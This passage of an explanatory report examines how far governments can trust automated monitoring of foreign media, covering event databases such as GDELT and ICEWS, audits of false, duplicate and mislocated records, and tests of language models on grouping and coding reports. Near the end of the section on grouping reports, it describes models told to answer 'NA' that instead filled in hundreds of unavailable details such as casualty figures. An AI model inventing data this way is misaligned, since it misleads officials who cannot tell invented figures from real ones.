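# How far governments can trust automated monitoring of foreign media

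## What is automated foreign media monitoring, and how do governments use it?

Automated media monitoring is software that collects news and other public reports and sorts, codes, scores or summarises them with little or no human reading. Governments use it on foreign newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters to track protests, troop movements and how one country's press writes about another. Older systems turn each report into a row of data and show officials the results as maps, graphs or alerts. Newer systems give officials a written briefing produced by a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can classify, translate, summarise and answer questions.

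Governments automate this monitoring because of the volume of material. In an interview with Bajak (2024), *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, said that no analyst of public sources there could take in all the media and other material that arrives every day.

### From translators to databases

Governments monitored foreign media long before they could automate the work. For half a century the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, an arm of the US government, gathered and translated news from around the world. According to *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, the Open Source Center succeeded it in 2005. In 2015 the CIA renamed the center the Open Source Enterprise and moved it into a new Directorate of Digital Innovation. Outsiders had long been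 able to subscribe to some of the translations and analyses, but the CIA ended this access at the close of 2013, citing the cost of the feed and the amount of foreign news already on the internet. As of 2015, it had no plans to resume access.

Translators produced text for people to read, but political scientists wanted data they could count. From the 1960s, they began to turn news into event records, which are rows of data recording who did what to whom, when and where. Each project needed a codebook, a set of written rules for defining event categories and deciding doubtful cases. Charles McClelland began the World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) in 1965, and its codebook was used until 2005. Schrodt (2023), in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology*, lists the people who applied it by hand to the New York Times: students in Santa Barbara, a contractor working for Ronald Reagan's National Security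 Council, and cadets at the US Naval Academy.

In the 1990s, Philip Schrodt's group at the University of Kansas wrote the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS), a program that coded Reuters stories about the Middle East without a human coder. Investment stayed small until 2007, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). *Precedents, Progress and Prospects in Political Event Data* (Schrodt 2012) quotes the project's director as saying that, for the US Pacific Command's region alone, ICEWS took in 6.5 million stories from 1998 to 2006, or 253 million lines of text. For a long time, only the Defense Department and a few academics could use the resulting data, according to Masad's *Getting Started with ICEWS in Python*.

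GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, is a free, fully automated database that has been open to anyone since its launch in April 2013. According to *GDELT 2.0*, the GDELT Project's announcement of the current version, the software adds new material every 15 minutes and machine-translates news from 65 languages as it comes in. Its reach made it popular with researchers and journalists, although Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) found many false and repeated records in it.

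POLECAT replaced ICEWS in April 2023, with a new codebook and with trained language models instead of hand-built word lists. The Political Instability Task Force, a research programme funded by the CIA, sponsors it, so there is a fairly direct line from the 1960s coders to today's intelligence agencies. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) has kept its human coders. They are trained researchers who read sources in more than 75 languages and record political violence and demonstrations, and the organisation publishes the data weekly after several rounds of internal review. Researchers often use the data as a benchmark for the automated databases.

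| Database | Coder | Sources | Period | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | Software, matching phrases against word lists | World news, 65 languages by machine translation | 1979 onwards | Every 15 minutes |
| ICEWS | Software, parsing sentences with large actor lists | English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic news | Public data from 1996 to March 2023 | Ended |
| POLECAT | Software, using trained language models | Over 1,000 sources, seven languages | 2018 onwards | Hourly, with weekly public release |
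| ACLED | Trained researchers | Local to international sources, over 75 languages | Varies by country | Weekly |

### How a sentence becomes a record

Wang and colleagues give this example: "Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad." An older type of coding program splits the sentence into subject, verb and object, then handles each part in turn.

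The software looks up the subject in an actor dictionary, a long list of names and titles and the body each belongs to. It would code "John Kerry" as the US government, for example. The entries need dates because people change jobs. Kerry represented the US government in 2014 but not in 2018. According to Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, the contractor's own description, the ICEWS list holds over 50,000 dated entries for named actors, plus some 700 generic actors such as "police" or "protestor".

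A second dictionary maps the verb phrase to a category in the codebook, so "complained about" becomes DISAPPROVE. The target is the Russian government because Kerry complained about Russia's conduct. The resulting row is "US government, disapprove, Russian government," which omits Assad even though the sentence names him.

The program still has to find the date and place elsewhere in the article, because the sentence contains neither. It typically takes the date from the dateline and the place from whatever towns or countries the text mentions. For Kerry's complaint, the place is close to guesswork. He might have been speaking in Washington or Geneva, and the only country the sentence mentions besides Russia is Syria, where the complaint almost certainly did not happen.

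Many databases then give each event a score, usually the Goldstein score, which runs from −10 for the most hostile kinds of event to +10 for the most cooperative. The score depends only on the event's category. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which tried out GDELT, points out that a protest by 10 people gets the same score as a protest by 10,000. GDELT also adds an article count and a tone score, which is meant to show how positive or negative a text is. In the sample row that ONS prints, for 2 p.m. on 1 February 2019, the United Kingdom expresses an intent to cooperate with the European Union. The row lists 120 articles, a tone of 2.4 and a Goldstein score of 3.0.

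Rows like this are useful for counting. An official can graph in seconds how often Washington criticised Moscow each month for ten years. But the rows don't record what the criticism was about, which is what mattered in Kerry's case.

One sentence can also yield several rows. Slides from Parus Analytics, Schrodt's consultancy, give the example of a report from Baghdad that Iraqi leaders criticised Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants in northern Iraq, in strikes that killed at least one woman. An early coder produced two rows from it, one for the Iraqi government criticising Turkey and one for Turkey attacking Kurdish rebels in Iraq, but neither recorded the woman's death.

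### What the codebook decides

GDELT and ICEWS both use the Conflict and Mediation Event Observations (CAMEO) codebook, which sorts events into 20 broad categories and about 250 finer ones. POLECAT uses CAMEO's successor, the Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records (PLOVER). The Open Event Data Alliance, the group of researchers who began PLOVER, kept only the broad categories, hoping that human coders would agree with one another more often. It moved the detail into separate fields for an event's mode (a protest may be a riot or a hunger strike) and context (corruption, elections, the environment). PLOVER's categories have changed between versions. The Alliance's list included DISAPPROVE, where Kerry's complaint belongs, but the list that Schrodt showed in 2023 omits it, and the nearest match is ACCUSE.

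These choices affect how a database records an event. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who went on hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. Under PLOVER, a report that he will begin a hunger strike counts as THREATEN, a report that he staged one counts as PROTEST, and a report that he ended it after negotiations counts as YIELD, a form of cooperation, though the wording of the three barely differs. ACLED would not record the hunger strike as a protest, because its codebook requires a public gathering of at least three people and rules out hunger strikes by individuals. Two databases can therefore give different totals for protests in Algeria without either being wrong.

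Word lists cope badly with phrases whose meaning depends on context. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "rolled into town", which means one thing after "an aid convoy" and another after "an armored column". The lists also take a lot of work to build. A team of 15 Arabic-speaking students spent 750 hours translating 9,000 verb patterns from English. Even after more than two decades of work, the open CAMEO dictionary had no pattern for carrying out a roadside bombing.

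POLECAT's builders trained classifiers on labelled articles instead. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Decide which types of event the article reports.
2. Assign a mode to each.
3. Assign a context.
4. Find the phrases that name the actor, the recipient, the place and the date.
5. Match those phrases to entries in Wikipedia or in a gazetteer of place names.
6. Give each actor a role, such as military.

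The software processes each article as a whole, so an event described over three sentences need not produce three rows. But the model takes in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), usually fewer than 450 words, and 28% of the stories in a sample of 20,000 were longer. Each classifier gives a score rather than a yes or no, which lets the operators choose how cautious to be. The operators found that the software reported too many events, so they publish only those that score above the 90th percentile.

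### How a language-model tool differs

A tool built on a large language model usually starts from a question. Suppose an embassy officer asks how newspapers in the region are covering a new trade agreement. The program searches a store of recent articles for matching passages, translates them if necessary, and passes them to the model with the question. The model writes a few paragraphs, often with links to the articles, rather than producing a row of data. Its answer has no fixed categories unless somebody supplies a codebook.

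Such a tool could have shown the officer that Kerry's complaint concerned Syria. But it also chooses the articles, translates them and picks out what matters before producing a single piece of prose, which is harder to check than an event record. A reader can compare the record's five fields with one article, but checking a briefing means considering all the articles behind it and those the search never returned.

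The two approaches can be combined. He and colleagues gave language models the PLOVER codebook and asked them to code events with it. They needed the standard measures to evaluate the models' coding.

### Precision, recall and F1

All of these measures test a system against a gold standard, a set of items that careful human experts have labelled. Suppose experts read every report from one country for a month and find 100 real protests. A monitoring system lists 80 protests, and 60 of them are on the experts' list.

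- Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct: 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of the true events that the system found: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

With looser settings, the system lists 200 protests, of which 90 are real. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 45% and F1 drops to 0.60. F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight, but they rarely matter equally in government decisions. A crisis desk worried about missing something might well prefer the looser settings, while an official drafting a public accusation would not.

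Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, can mislead badly when events are rare. If 100 articles in 10,000 report a protest, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. This is a reason to be careful with Lockheed Martin's figures for ICEWS. The company says its event data is more than 80% accurate, and it gives the accuracy of its crisis forecasts as above 80% in one passage and above 90% in another. Without precision and recall, readers cannot tell from these figures how many crises the system missed.

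Published recall figures can be very low. Halterman and colleagues cite a test on Nigeria in which a database built with the CAMEO word lists found between 0% and 30% of the events that human coders found, for five types of protest and violence. He and colleagues report macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over the categories so that a rare one counts as much as a common one. Four language models averaged 0.457 when given only the names of PLOVER's categories, and 0.633 when also given definitions, examples and rules for doubtful cases. An older word-list coder scored much lower than that, and a specialised system with a hand-built decision tree scored higher, at 0.824. The four language models were small open models, far weaker than the best current ones, so the scores are better evidence for the value of a full codebook than for the limits of language models.

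The human labels used to test these systems may also be unreliable. Schrodt noted in 2012 that in one well-known comparison the human coders picked the right detailed category only 25% to 50% of the time. When people disagree that much, a system's score depends heavily on whose labels the testers used.

### Tools that governments have disclosed

Most of the public evidence is American, partly because US agencies publish inventories of the AI they use.

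The State Department's Northstar, launched in spring 2024, is the clearest case of a language-model tool for foreign media. In June 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said it took in a million articles a day from a couple of hundred countries in over 100 languages, and could translate and synthesise them at once, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. He presented it as a tool for public diplomacy officers, who deal with foreign press and opinion. His remarks did not include an error rate, a list of sources or the name of the underlying model. BABL AI's *State Department Unveils Enterprise Data and AI Strategy to Transform U.S. Diplomacy*, on the strategy of September 2025, still lists Northstar among the department's successes.

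Media summaries also pass through the State Department's general chat tool. The tool has reached 62,000 employees, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which paid for part of the work. In 2023, the department produced an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day, alongside media summaries and trade analyses.

The State Department uses different methods to forecast conflict. A December 2024 copy of its *AI Inventory* lists a suite of models that its conflict bureau was developing to predict interstate war, mass mobilisation and mass killings. The models are statistical, including decision trees and neural networks, and use public political, social and economic datasets. The entry does not name the datasets, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include GDELT or ICEWS. The inventory also describes software for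 the department's counter-propaganda analysts that scores the sentiment of texts in several languages, sorts texts by topic and finds near-identical copies. CDO Magazine's *US State Department Removes Several AI Use Cases* reported that the department removed nine entries from the inventory in 2024, many of them on media and digital content, although some appear to have been duplicates.

The CIA's equivalent is Osiris, a chat application that works on public and commercially available data. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use it. Mulchandani told Bajak that they use it mainly for summarisation. The model gives an overview, and analysts then look into specifics. They must still be able to explain the data they cite and how they reached a conclusion. By May 2024, Osiris was the only widely used language-model system the agency had disclosed. Mulchandani declined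 to name the vendors, and the CIA's other large language model projects are secret.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI the year before to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He also spoke of more than 300 AI projects and of AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it, a claim that Defense One's account does not make. Ellis said in the same speech that the AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them. The report's subject and readers are not public, and it is not known whether its sources included foreign media. It is therefore evidence of how much writing the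 CIA will leave to software, but it doesn't show how well software reads the press.

Some systems become publicly known only when something goes wrong. On 24 November 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) confirmed a breach of an open-source analysis system, which it does not name, that affected the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A source told Starks that the hackers had reached no classified information. Ben Bernstein, an outside security adviser, suggested that this was little reassurance, since an adversary who can see what analysts search for learns what the United States is watching and what it is overlooking.

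The European Commission runs the Europe Media Monitor, which gathers news reports from the web. In 2012 Schrodt listed it among the aggregators that offered about 4,000 sources, and event-data researchers downloaded stories from it. Britain's Office for National Statistics studied GDELT around 2019 as a possible source on disasters and published examples of the inaccuracies it found, which most users of such data do not do. Semafor reports that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024, but does not say for what purpose.

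### The decisions these tools feed

Governments most often use automated monitoring to decide what to read first, and this is also the best-documented use. It is the purpose of both Osiris and Northstar. A mistake wastes some of an analyst's time or causes the agency to miss a story because nobody opened it.

Crisis alerts are a more demanding use of monitoring. ICEWS offered rolling six-month forecasts for 167 countries, covering domestic political crisis, international crisis, ethnic or religious violence, insurgency and rebellion. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, likewise lists detecting early signs of conflict among the things AI already does in diplomacy, along with sorting consular email. Lockheed Martin also describes a use in military posture, saying ICEWS lets the commanders of US forces in each region allocate resources according to risk and track whether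 the allocation is working.

The connection is looser for travel warnings, aid and sanctions. Officials also draw on embassy cables, partner governments and secret intelligence, and a monitoring tool's output may reach them only as a line in a summary. Each decision still depends on particular fields of the event record. A travel warning depends on place and date, because a riot recorded in the wrong province or year could lead to a warning for the wrong place or time. Aid depends on place and scale, and a Goldstein score ignores scale. Sanctions depend on the actor, because a government that freezes a general's assets has to be right that his unit, and not another, did what the report describes.

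## Did the reported event happen, and is it counted once?

Machine-coded event data contains records of events that never happened, which are no use to a travel desk, and repeated records of the same event, which make counts misleading. Most of the evidence concerns GDELT, because since 2013 it has published a web link with most of its records, so researchers can check them against the articles.

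### Events that never happened

In 2014 GDELT recorded a prayer meeting as a protest. The article said that Pope Francis hoped to "demonstrate the power of prayer" with the Israeli and Palestinian presidents at the Vatican, and the word "demonstrate" triggered the protest category. Saraf and Ramakrishnan (2016), in *EMBERS AutoGSR*, found that ICEWS had similarly recorded a protest from a sentence about the Islamic State having demonstrated how firm its structure was. Their own system, which codes protests in ten Latin American countries, ignores a protest word if certain other words appear near it. It also discards sports pages, because sports reporters use words like "attack" to describe matches.

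A sentence can use a word in the right sense and still report no event. When the Venezuelan opposition politician Henrique Capriles called off a march in Caracas, ICEWS recorded the march as a protest. *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (Hong, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GDELT recorded a president yielding when the source sentence said that President Trump was not conceding.

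A program can also mistake a planned or past event for a new one. A union's announcement of a march, a report on the march and an article on its tenth anniversary may all use almost the same verb phrase. A program that codes one sentence at a time can easily miss the words elsewhere in the article that show which of the three it is coding. It may then record the old march under the anniversary article's date, as if it were a new protest. Wang and colleagues blame this sentence-by-sentence method for failing to separate new events from new reports of past ones.

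### Why rare events bring mostly false alarms

When an event is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a ministry's software scans 100,000 sentences, of which 10 report an attack on a border post. It catches 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990 sentences, or about 100. The ministry therefore receives about 109 alerts, of which 9 are true.

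About 8% of the alerts are true, although the software judged 99.9% of the sentences correctly. For half of the alerts to be true, it could wrongly flag only about one sentence in 11,000.

Now suppose a war begins and 1,000 of the 100,000 sentences report attacks. With the same error rates, the software gives 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, so precision rises to 90%. Its alerts are therefore far less reliable in the quiet weeks before a crisis, when an early warning would be most useful, than during the crisis itself.

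This is why most systems begin with a keyword filter, which throws out irrelevant material so that true reports make up a larger share of what remains. Even then, in Saraf and Ramakrishnan's experience, about eight articles containing a protest word are irrelevant for every one that reports a protest. The same arithmetic applies to language models. If a vendor tests a model on a set in which half the articles report protests, the model's precision will be much higher in that test than on a normal day's news.

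### One event, many rows

On 20 February 2022, gunmen ambushed and killed three people in San Carlos City in the Philippines. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a human-coded record of terrorist attacks, has one entry for the ambush. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the entry, which draws on eight articles published over three days. Some reported the killings, others reported that the police had begun an investigation, and in one, officials suggested that the gunmen had mistaken their victims for someone else. One article placed the attack "on Sunday" in a named village, while another gave the city, province and date.

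A trained researcher can tell that all of these refer to one ambush. Software that codes each sentence separately may record a police statement made on 22 February as another attack that day.

GDELT's documentation doesn't make clear how much of this repetition it removes. Weller and McCubbins (2014) complained in *Raining on the Parade* that 30 articles about one event would create 30 events. A reader replied that GDELT merges records if the actors, action and place are identical, and stores the number of articles in a separate column. Hong and colleagues also describe GDELT merging some records as it imports data. But the ONS found no explanation of how GDELT combines articles into events, so outsiders cannot reconstruct that step.

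If the reader's account is right, any difference between two reports can stop them from being merged. One newspaper may write "farmers" where another writes "protesters". Place names cause the same problem. Sample rows in Joshi's slide deck, *Global Database of Event, Language and Tone*, list "New Delhi" and "Delhi" as separate places about seven kilometres apart. The database could therefore count one demonstration twice.

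A single article can also produce many rows. While trying to count protests in India by district, Joshi, a computer scientist at The Citadel, found that one Kashmir Times article had generated 29 rows under 14 event codes. A four-paragraph story about vaccination rules at the University of Oregon appeared 186 times, while a long New York Times live page on Israel and Gaza appeared once. Some of the extra rows are legitimate, since one report can cover several events, as the Baghdad report on Turkey's strikes did. Many come from coding each pair of actors, and each verb, as a separate event.

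The number of articles per event depends on the kind of event. The dataset in *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) has 138,826 articles for 42,347 reported protests in the United States, or about three each. In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025), Cai, Chen and colleagues matched 27,441 articles to 470 natural disasters and terrorist attacks, or about 58 each. Coverage rose with the number of deaths and with the GDP of the country where the event happened. Counting each article as a separate event will therefore tend to overstate the number of events in rich countries more than in poor ones.

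Repetition can also look like confirmation. The ONS's sample row on Britain and the European Union listed 120 articles. These might be the work of 120 reporters or one news agency report that 120 websites copied, and an official can't tell which from the number alone.

Duplicate records result partly from how the datasets were designed. According to Wang and colleagues, neither GDELT nor ICEWS was built to remove them, and some users have treated them as a sign that an event was important. Counting repeated records is a reasonable way to measure press attention, but a bad way to count protests.

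### What the audits found

In the best-known check, Wang and colleagues tried to retrieve the article behind each of GDELT's protest records up to 2 July 2014. They then removed duplicates and records that failed keyword and date tests, and used a machine-learning classifier to judge the rest.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Protest records | 431,549 |
| Records with a working link | 344,481 |
| Unique events left after filtering | 113,932 |
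| Of these, actual protests (49.5%) | about 56,400 |

Even after a careful clean-up, only half of the remaining records referred to actual protests, according to a classifier. The classifier could be wrong too, but its result roughly matched a set of 1,000 records that people had coded.

The article's headline figure is lower, with only 21% of GDELT's valid links indicating a true protest. The printed numbers don't produce that figure, because 56,400 is about 16% of 344,481. The difference may arise because several records often share a link, so there were fewer distinct links than records. About 269,000 distinct links would give 21%, but the article doesn't report that count. It is safer to say that between 16% and 21% of the checkable material led to a distinct, real protest.

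Many of the 79% of GDELT's reported events left out of the 21% figure were repeats of real protests, though the article does not say how many. People often misread the figure. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers worked, announced that only 21% of the reported events referred to real protests, which wrongly suggests that all the rest were invented. The 49.5% figure is more relevant to an official who opens a single alert, though it is generous because it was calculated after the filtering. The 21% is closer to what an official counting protests needs. Neither figure covers the about 87,000 records whose links no longer worked.

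ICEWS did much better than GDELT. After keyword filtering, about 80% of its protest records referred to protests, and fewer than 20% of its recorded events were duplicates. The comparison is rough because the GDELT records had also passed date and duplicate checks, though these should, if anything, have helped GDELT. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in both databases when they tested the other 19 event categories.

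Hong and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, checked a newer sample of 1,200 GDELT records from 2021 whose links still worked. Three researchers read 400 each. In English-language articles the event type was right 56% of the time and the participants 55%. In other languages both figures were about 53%. The test was lenient, because an incomplete entry still counted as correct. Only one person judged each record, so it is unknown how often the judges would have disagreed. They don't report how many records had both fields right, but in English the share can't be above 55% and could be far lower.

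The paper's test for duplicates used 48 days of US data from 2021 and treated two records as the same event if the participants, type and place matched and the dates fell within 24 hours. By this rule, 1,367,141 of 6,640,748 records, or 20.6%, were redundant. The sample is about three times the size implied by the paper's own totals for US events, so it may include other countries. The rule also misses duplicates whose details are recorded differently, such as the same protest under "Delhi" and "New Delhi", so 20.6% is probably an underestimate.

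GDELT appears to overcount protests in India. According to Joshi, it reported 59,422 protest events there in 2016, against 9,600 in ACLED and 8,500 in ICEWS. Some of the gap arises because ACLED defines protests more narrowly and because any database misses events. But given what the audits found, a sixfold difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, found that academic papers usually mention the problem of false records but often leave them in. They list a European Commission document on a conflict-risk model among the works that use GDELT unfiltered. The model supports the EU's conflict-prevention strategy.

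### Ways to remove the repeats

The simplest way to avoid counting an event twice is to compare the text of articles. *Investigating Forecasting Capabilities of Narrative Networks on Emerging Stories* (2026) used GDELT to find articles on three events, including protests in Iran, then downloaded the full text and removed near-identical copies. This works well when newspapers reprint the same agency report, but not when two journalists describe the same march in their own words.

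GDELT users who don't have the text can look for reprints in the data. Hong and colleagues infer that one outlet copied another if the two outlets' articles on the same event have the same length and tone score and mention the event in the same sentence position. An official could use this method to see whether 120 articles come from a few original reports, although it would miss paraphrased copies.

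Joshi tried merging rows by their fields instead. Her simplest rule, one event per article, reduced the Kashmir Times article from 29 rows to one. She rejected that rule because it combined quite different events. The table gives the number of protests in 2020 under her other rules.

| Rule for merging rows | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| None (GDELT as published) | 48,693 | 218,947 |
| Same article, date, place and broad category | 31,140 | 148,861 |
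| Same article, place and broad category, any date in the year | 30,898 | 148,020 |
| Previous rule, then same actors, date, place and broad category | 17,920 | 84,825 |
| Previous rule, but ignoring the date | 12,860 | 46,153 |

The number of Indian protests in 2020 could be 49,000 or 13,000, depending on the rule for merging duplicate reports, which readers of a chart would never see. The strictest rule is not clearly the best. If it ignores dates, it counts farmers' protests in Delhi in January and November as one protest. A rule that keeps the date can count one protest more than once if newspapers reported it on different days. When Joshi made the slides, she had not yet checked the merged events by hand or against ACLED and ICEWS, so the table can't show which total is closest to the truth.

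These merging rules also don't remove false events such as the Pope's protest. To filter these out, Beieler (2013), who helped build GDELT, recommended keeping only "root" events, those that appear in an article's first paragraph. His maps showed that this lost few locations. Some researchers also require a minimum number of sources. But the root filter might well keep the Pope's protest, because the sentence about it reads like the opening of a news story, and a minimum number of sources favours a widely reprinted mistake over a real protest that only one local paper covered.

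A program can also learn to spot duplicates from examples. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) describes a classifier trained this way on Colombian news. Researchers labelled articles by hand and found that 734 (24.2%) were duplicates covering 189 events. They trained the classifier on pairs of articles, using clues such as the number of days between the two event dates and whether the first place mentioned was the same. They then set the cutoff so that the overall share of duplicates came close to the share found by hand. This gets the total about right, but the program could still be merging the wrong pairs.

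Saraf and Ramakrishnan's system suggests a record for each article, at least two analysts check it, and a third settles any disagreement. The software then looks for duplicates by comparing each protest's place, date, reason and group, and whether it was violent. This comparison works better because people have already corrected the fields, but the checking takes up analysts' time, which governments hoped to save.

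Hoffmann and colleagues searched for protests in six European countries from 2015 to 2020 and got 379,747 events, with more than 1.36 million links to follow. Random samples contained many false records, including real protests with the wrong place or date. To get a usable list, the team had to translate articles by machine, train classifiers and code a sample by hand.

### Do language models group reports better?

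A language model can process a whole article, so it should be less likely than a word list to misinterpret a cancelled march or the phrase "power of prayer". Grouping reports of the same event is harder, because the evidence that two reports match may be spread across both.

Gu and colleagues tested this on the GTD's workflow. Full-time GTD researchers group the articles because that is the harder job, while supervised interns and part-time staff do much of the later coding. The experts sorted 500 documents from February 2022, a month chosen because the war in Ukraine produced many new events, into 371 sets, each covering one event. Gu and colleagues then tested whether software could reproduce those sets.

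| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sets identical to the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, as in the GTD's existing system | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini comparing pairs of documents | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 105 |
| GPT-4o-mini after splitting up digests | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 203 |

The embedding method turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups documents whose numbers are close. It seldom put a document in the wrong set, but it missed about half of those that belonged. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, a simple instruction to decide whether two articles described the same incident. It did poorly until they had it split news digests into separate incidents before comparing them, because a weekly round-up of ten attacks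 resembles reports of all ten.

The best method matched 203 of the 371 sets, or 55%. That is a large improvement on word overlap for an analyst who wants to find related articles. But nearly half of the events still had at least one article missing or one that didn't belong, which matters to a government that wants to count attacks.

These results are a poor guide to what the strongest models can now do. Gu and colleagues published grouping scores for GPT-4o-mini but not for the larger models they tried, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that a preliminary check found none of the larger models significantly better, but those models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

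Cost may be the more lasting obstacle. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. Five hundred documents make about 125,000 pairs, but the million articles that the State Department's Northstar takes in each day make about 500 billion. No ministry will pay for a language model to compare them all. Gu and colleagues suggest using a cheap similarity test to pick out likely matches for the model to compare. They also tried grouping documents around summaries that a model writes and updates, which cost less than a third as much as comparing pairs but reached an F1 of only 0.38. Either way, an agency with a lot of material will depend on the cheap first step, and the language model can't group reports that this step fails to match.

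The researchers also had models fill in nine details for each event, such as the target, the weapon and the number killed. Experts who saw GPT-4o-mini's suggestions finished 25% faster than experts who worked alone. They accepted its answer for the country 92% of the time and for the exact location about 40% of the time. Adding the codebook's definitions to the instructions improved several answers, including those for the location and the number wounded.

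The models did worst when the articles lacked a detail. They were instructed to answer "NA" in such cases, but of the 726 details that experts had marked as unavailable, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an answer for 533 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 554. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the eight models on this test, still filled in 442. GDELT often leaves a field blank when its software finds nothing, and an official can see the gap. An invented casualty figure looks the same as a real one, so the official has no reason to check it.

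## Does the record say correctly who did what, and where?

In November 2011, Agence France-Presse reported from Beijing that more than 7,000 workers had gone on strike at a factory near Dongguan, in the southern province of Guangdong. ICEWS recorded the strike as taking place in Beijing. *Lost in Space* (Lee, Liu and Ward, 2016) uses this case to show that a record can describe a real event, counted once, and still give the wrong city. Records of real events can also name the wrong actor or the wrong kind of action.

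### How software chooses a place

The software first finds all the place names in an article. It then looks each one up in a gazetteer to work out which place it refers to. Finally, it selects the place where the event happened.

Software can go wrong in fairly obvious ways when it finds names in a report and looks them up. English-language reports spell the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor in at least four ways. Reports on Ukraine's 2014 revolution often placed events in Mariinsky Park without naming Kyiv. "Durham" may be the city in North Carolina or the one in England, and the software has to work out which from the surrounding words.

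Identifying where an event happened is harder. Nine out of ten articles that Lee and colleagues examined named more than one place. In 250 articles about protests in China, they found 614 place names, of which only 314 were places where the protest happened. The rest included the reporter's location, an interviewee's home town and the site of an earlier protest.

The databases used simple rules to decide where an event happened. According to Lee and colleagues, ICEWS took the place name closest to the verb describing the event. Phoenix, a database from the Open Event Data Alliance, took the place the article mentioned most often and earliest.

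Both rules can fail because of how journalists write. A news agency report usually opens with a dateline giving the city where the reporter filed the story, and the main event comes next. The place nearest the verb is therefore often the dateline city. Capitals also appear in stories about other places because ministries, parliaments and spokespeople are there. When about 500 textile workers blocked a railway in Heilongjiang, in China's far north-east, ICEWS recorded that protest in Beijing too. The article mentioned Beijing only as the destination of a delayed train and as the place where parliament was meeting.

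Both databases also treated each article as describing events in one place, but more than 30% of the Syrian articles described events in several. If an article reports air strikes on three towns, a database that allows only one place per article will omit two of them.

### How often the place is wrong

Lee and colleagues read 250 articles for each of three countries, noted where the events happened and compared their answers with the databases.

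| Articles | Database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in China | ICEWS | Over 30 too many in Beijing, over 30 missing from Guangdong |
| Fighting in the Democratic Republic of Congo | ICEWS | 67% of places correct, over 20 events too many in Kinshasa, over 30 missing from North Kivu |
| Fighting in Syria | Phoenix | 31% of places correct, no place given for 129 articles, 10 events placed outside Syria |

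Four of the Syrian events ended up in Pennsylvania.

The errors in China and Congo are more worrying than the ones in Pennsylvania because they look plausible and all move events from the provinces to the capital. Random errors would blur a map of events but leave it roughly right. With these errors, an official looking at the map would see unrest in Beijing or Kinshasa, where it would threaten the government most, and calm in the places where people were striking or fighting.

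Lee and colleagues then trained software to classify each place name as the scene of an event or not, using the words around it, how often it appeared and whether its sentence described an action. A name after "in" or "outside" is more likely to be the scene, while a name followed by a month is probably a dateline. The best versions classified 75% of the place names correctly for China and Syria, and 84% for Congo. Treating every place name as a scene would have been right for between 51% and 59% of them. But the software needed hand-labelled articles for each country, so extending it to the whole world would take a lot of labelling.

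*Geolocating Political Events in Text* (Halterman, 2019) used 8,000 labelled sentences to train a neural network to link each event to its place, and the network matched human performance. The method would help with a sentence that mentions two attacks in two towns, but less with the Dongguan strike, because the article's opening sentence gave only the dateline and "southern Chinese" and the province was named later.

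GDELT has also done poorly at the local level. In *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence*, Hammond and Weidmann (2014) compared it with two hand-coded conflict datasets and found a mediocre overall correlation and major geographic bias in how it recorded local events. They suggested that researchers studying local conflict might want to wait for a more reliable way of assigning places.

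### A check against an independent record

A comparison with human coders shows whether software read an article as a person would, but the article itself may be wrong or incomplete. *Human Rights Violations in Space* (Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues, 2021) uses an independent source, the Colombian research centre CINEP. CINEP has documented the country's conflict for over 40 years, using regional newspapers, victims' testimony and reports from government and non-governmental organisations. The paper compares CINEP's record of attacks on civilians by the FARC, the country's main guerrilla group, from 2002 to 2009 with ICEWS and with the Georeferenced Event Dataset (GED), which human coders at Uppsala University's conflict data programme compile.

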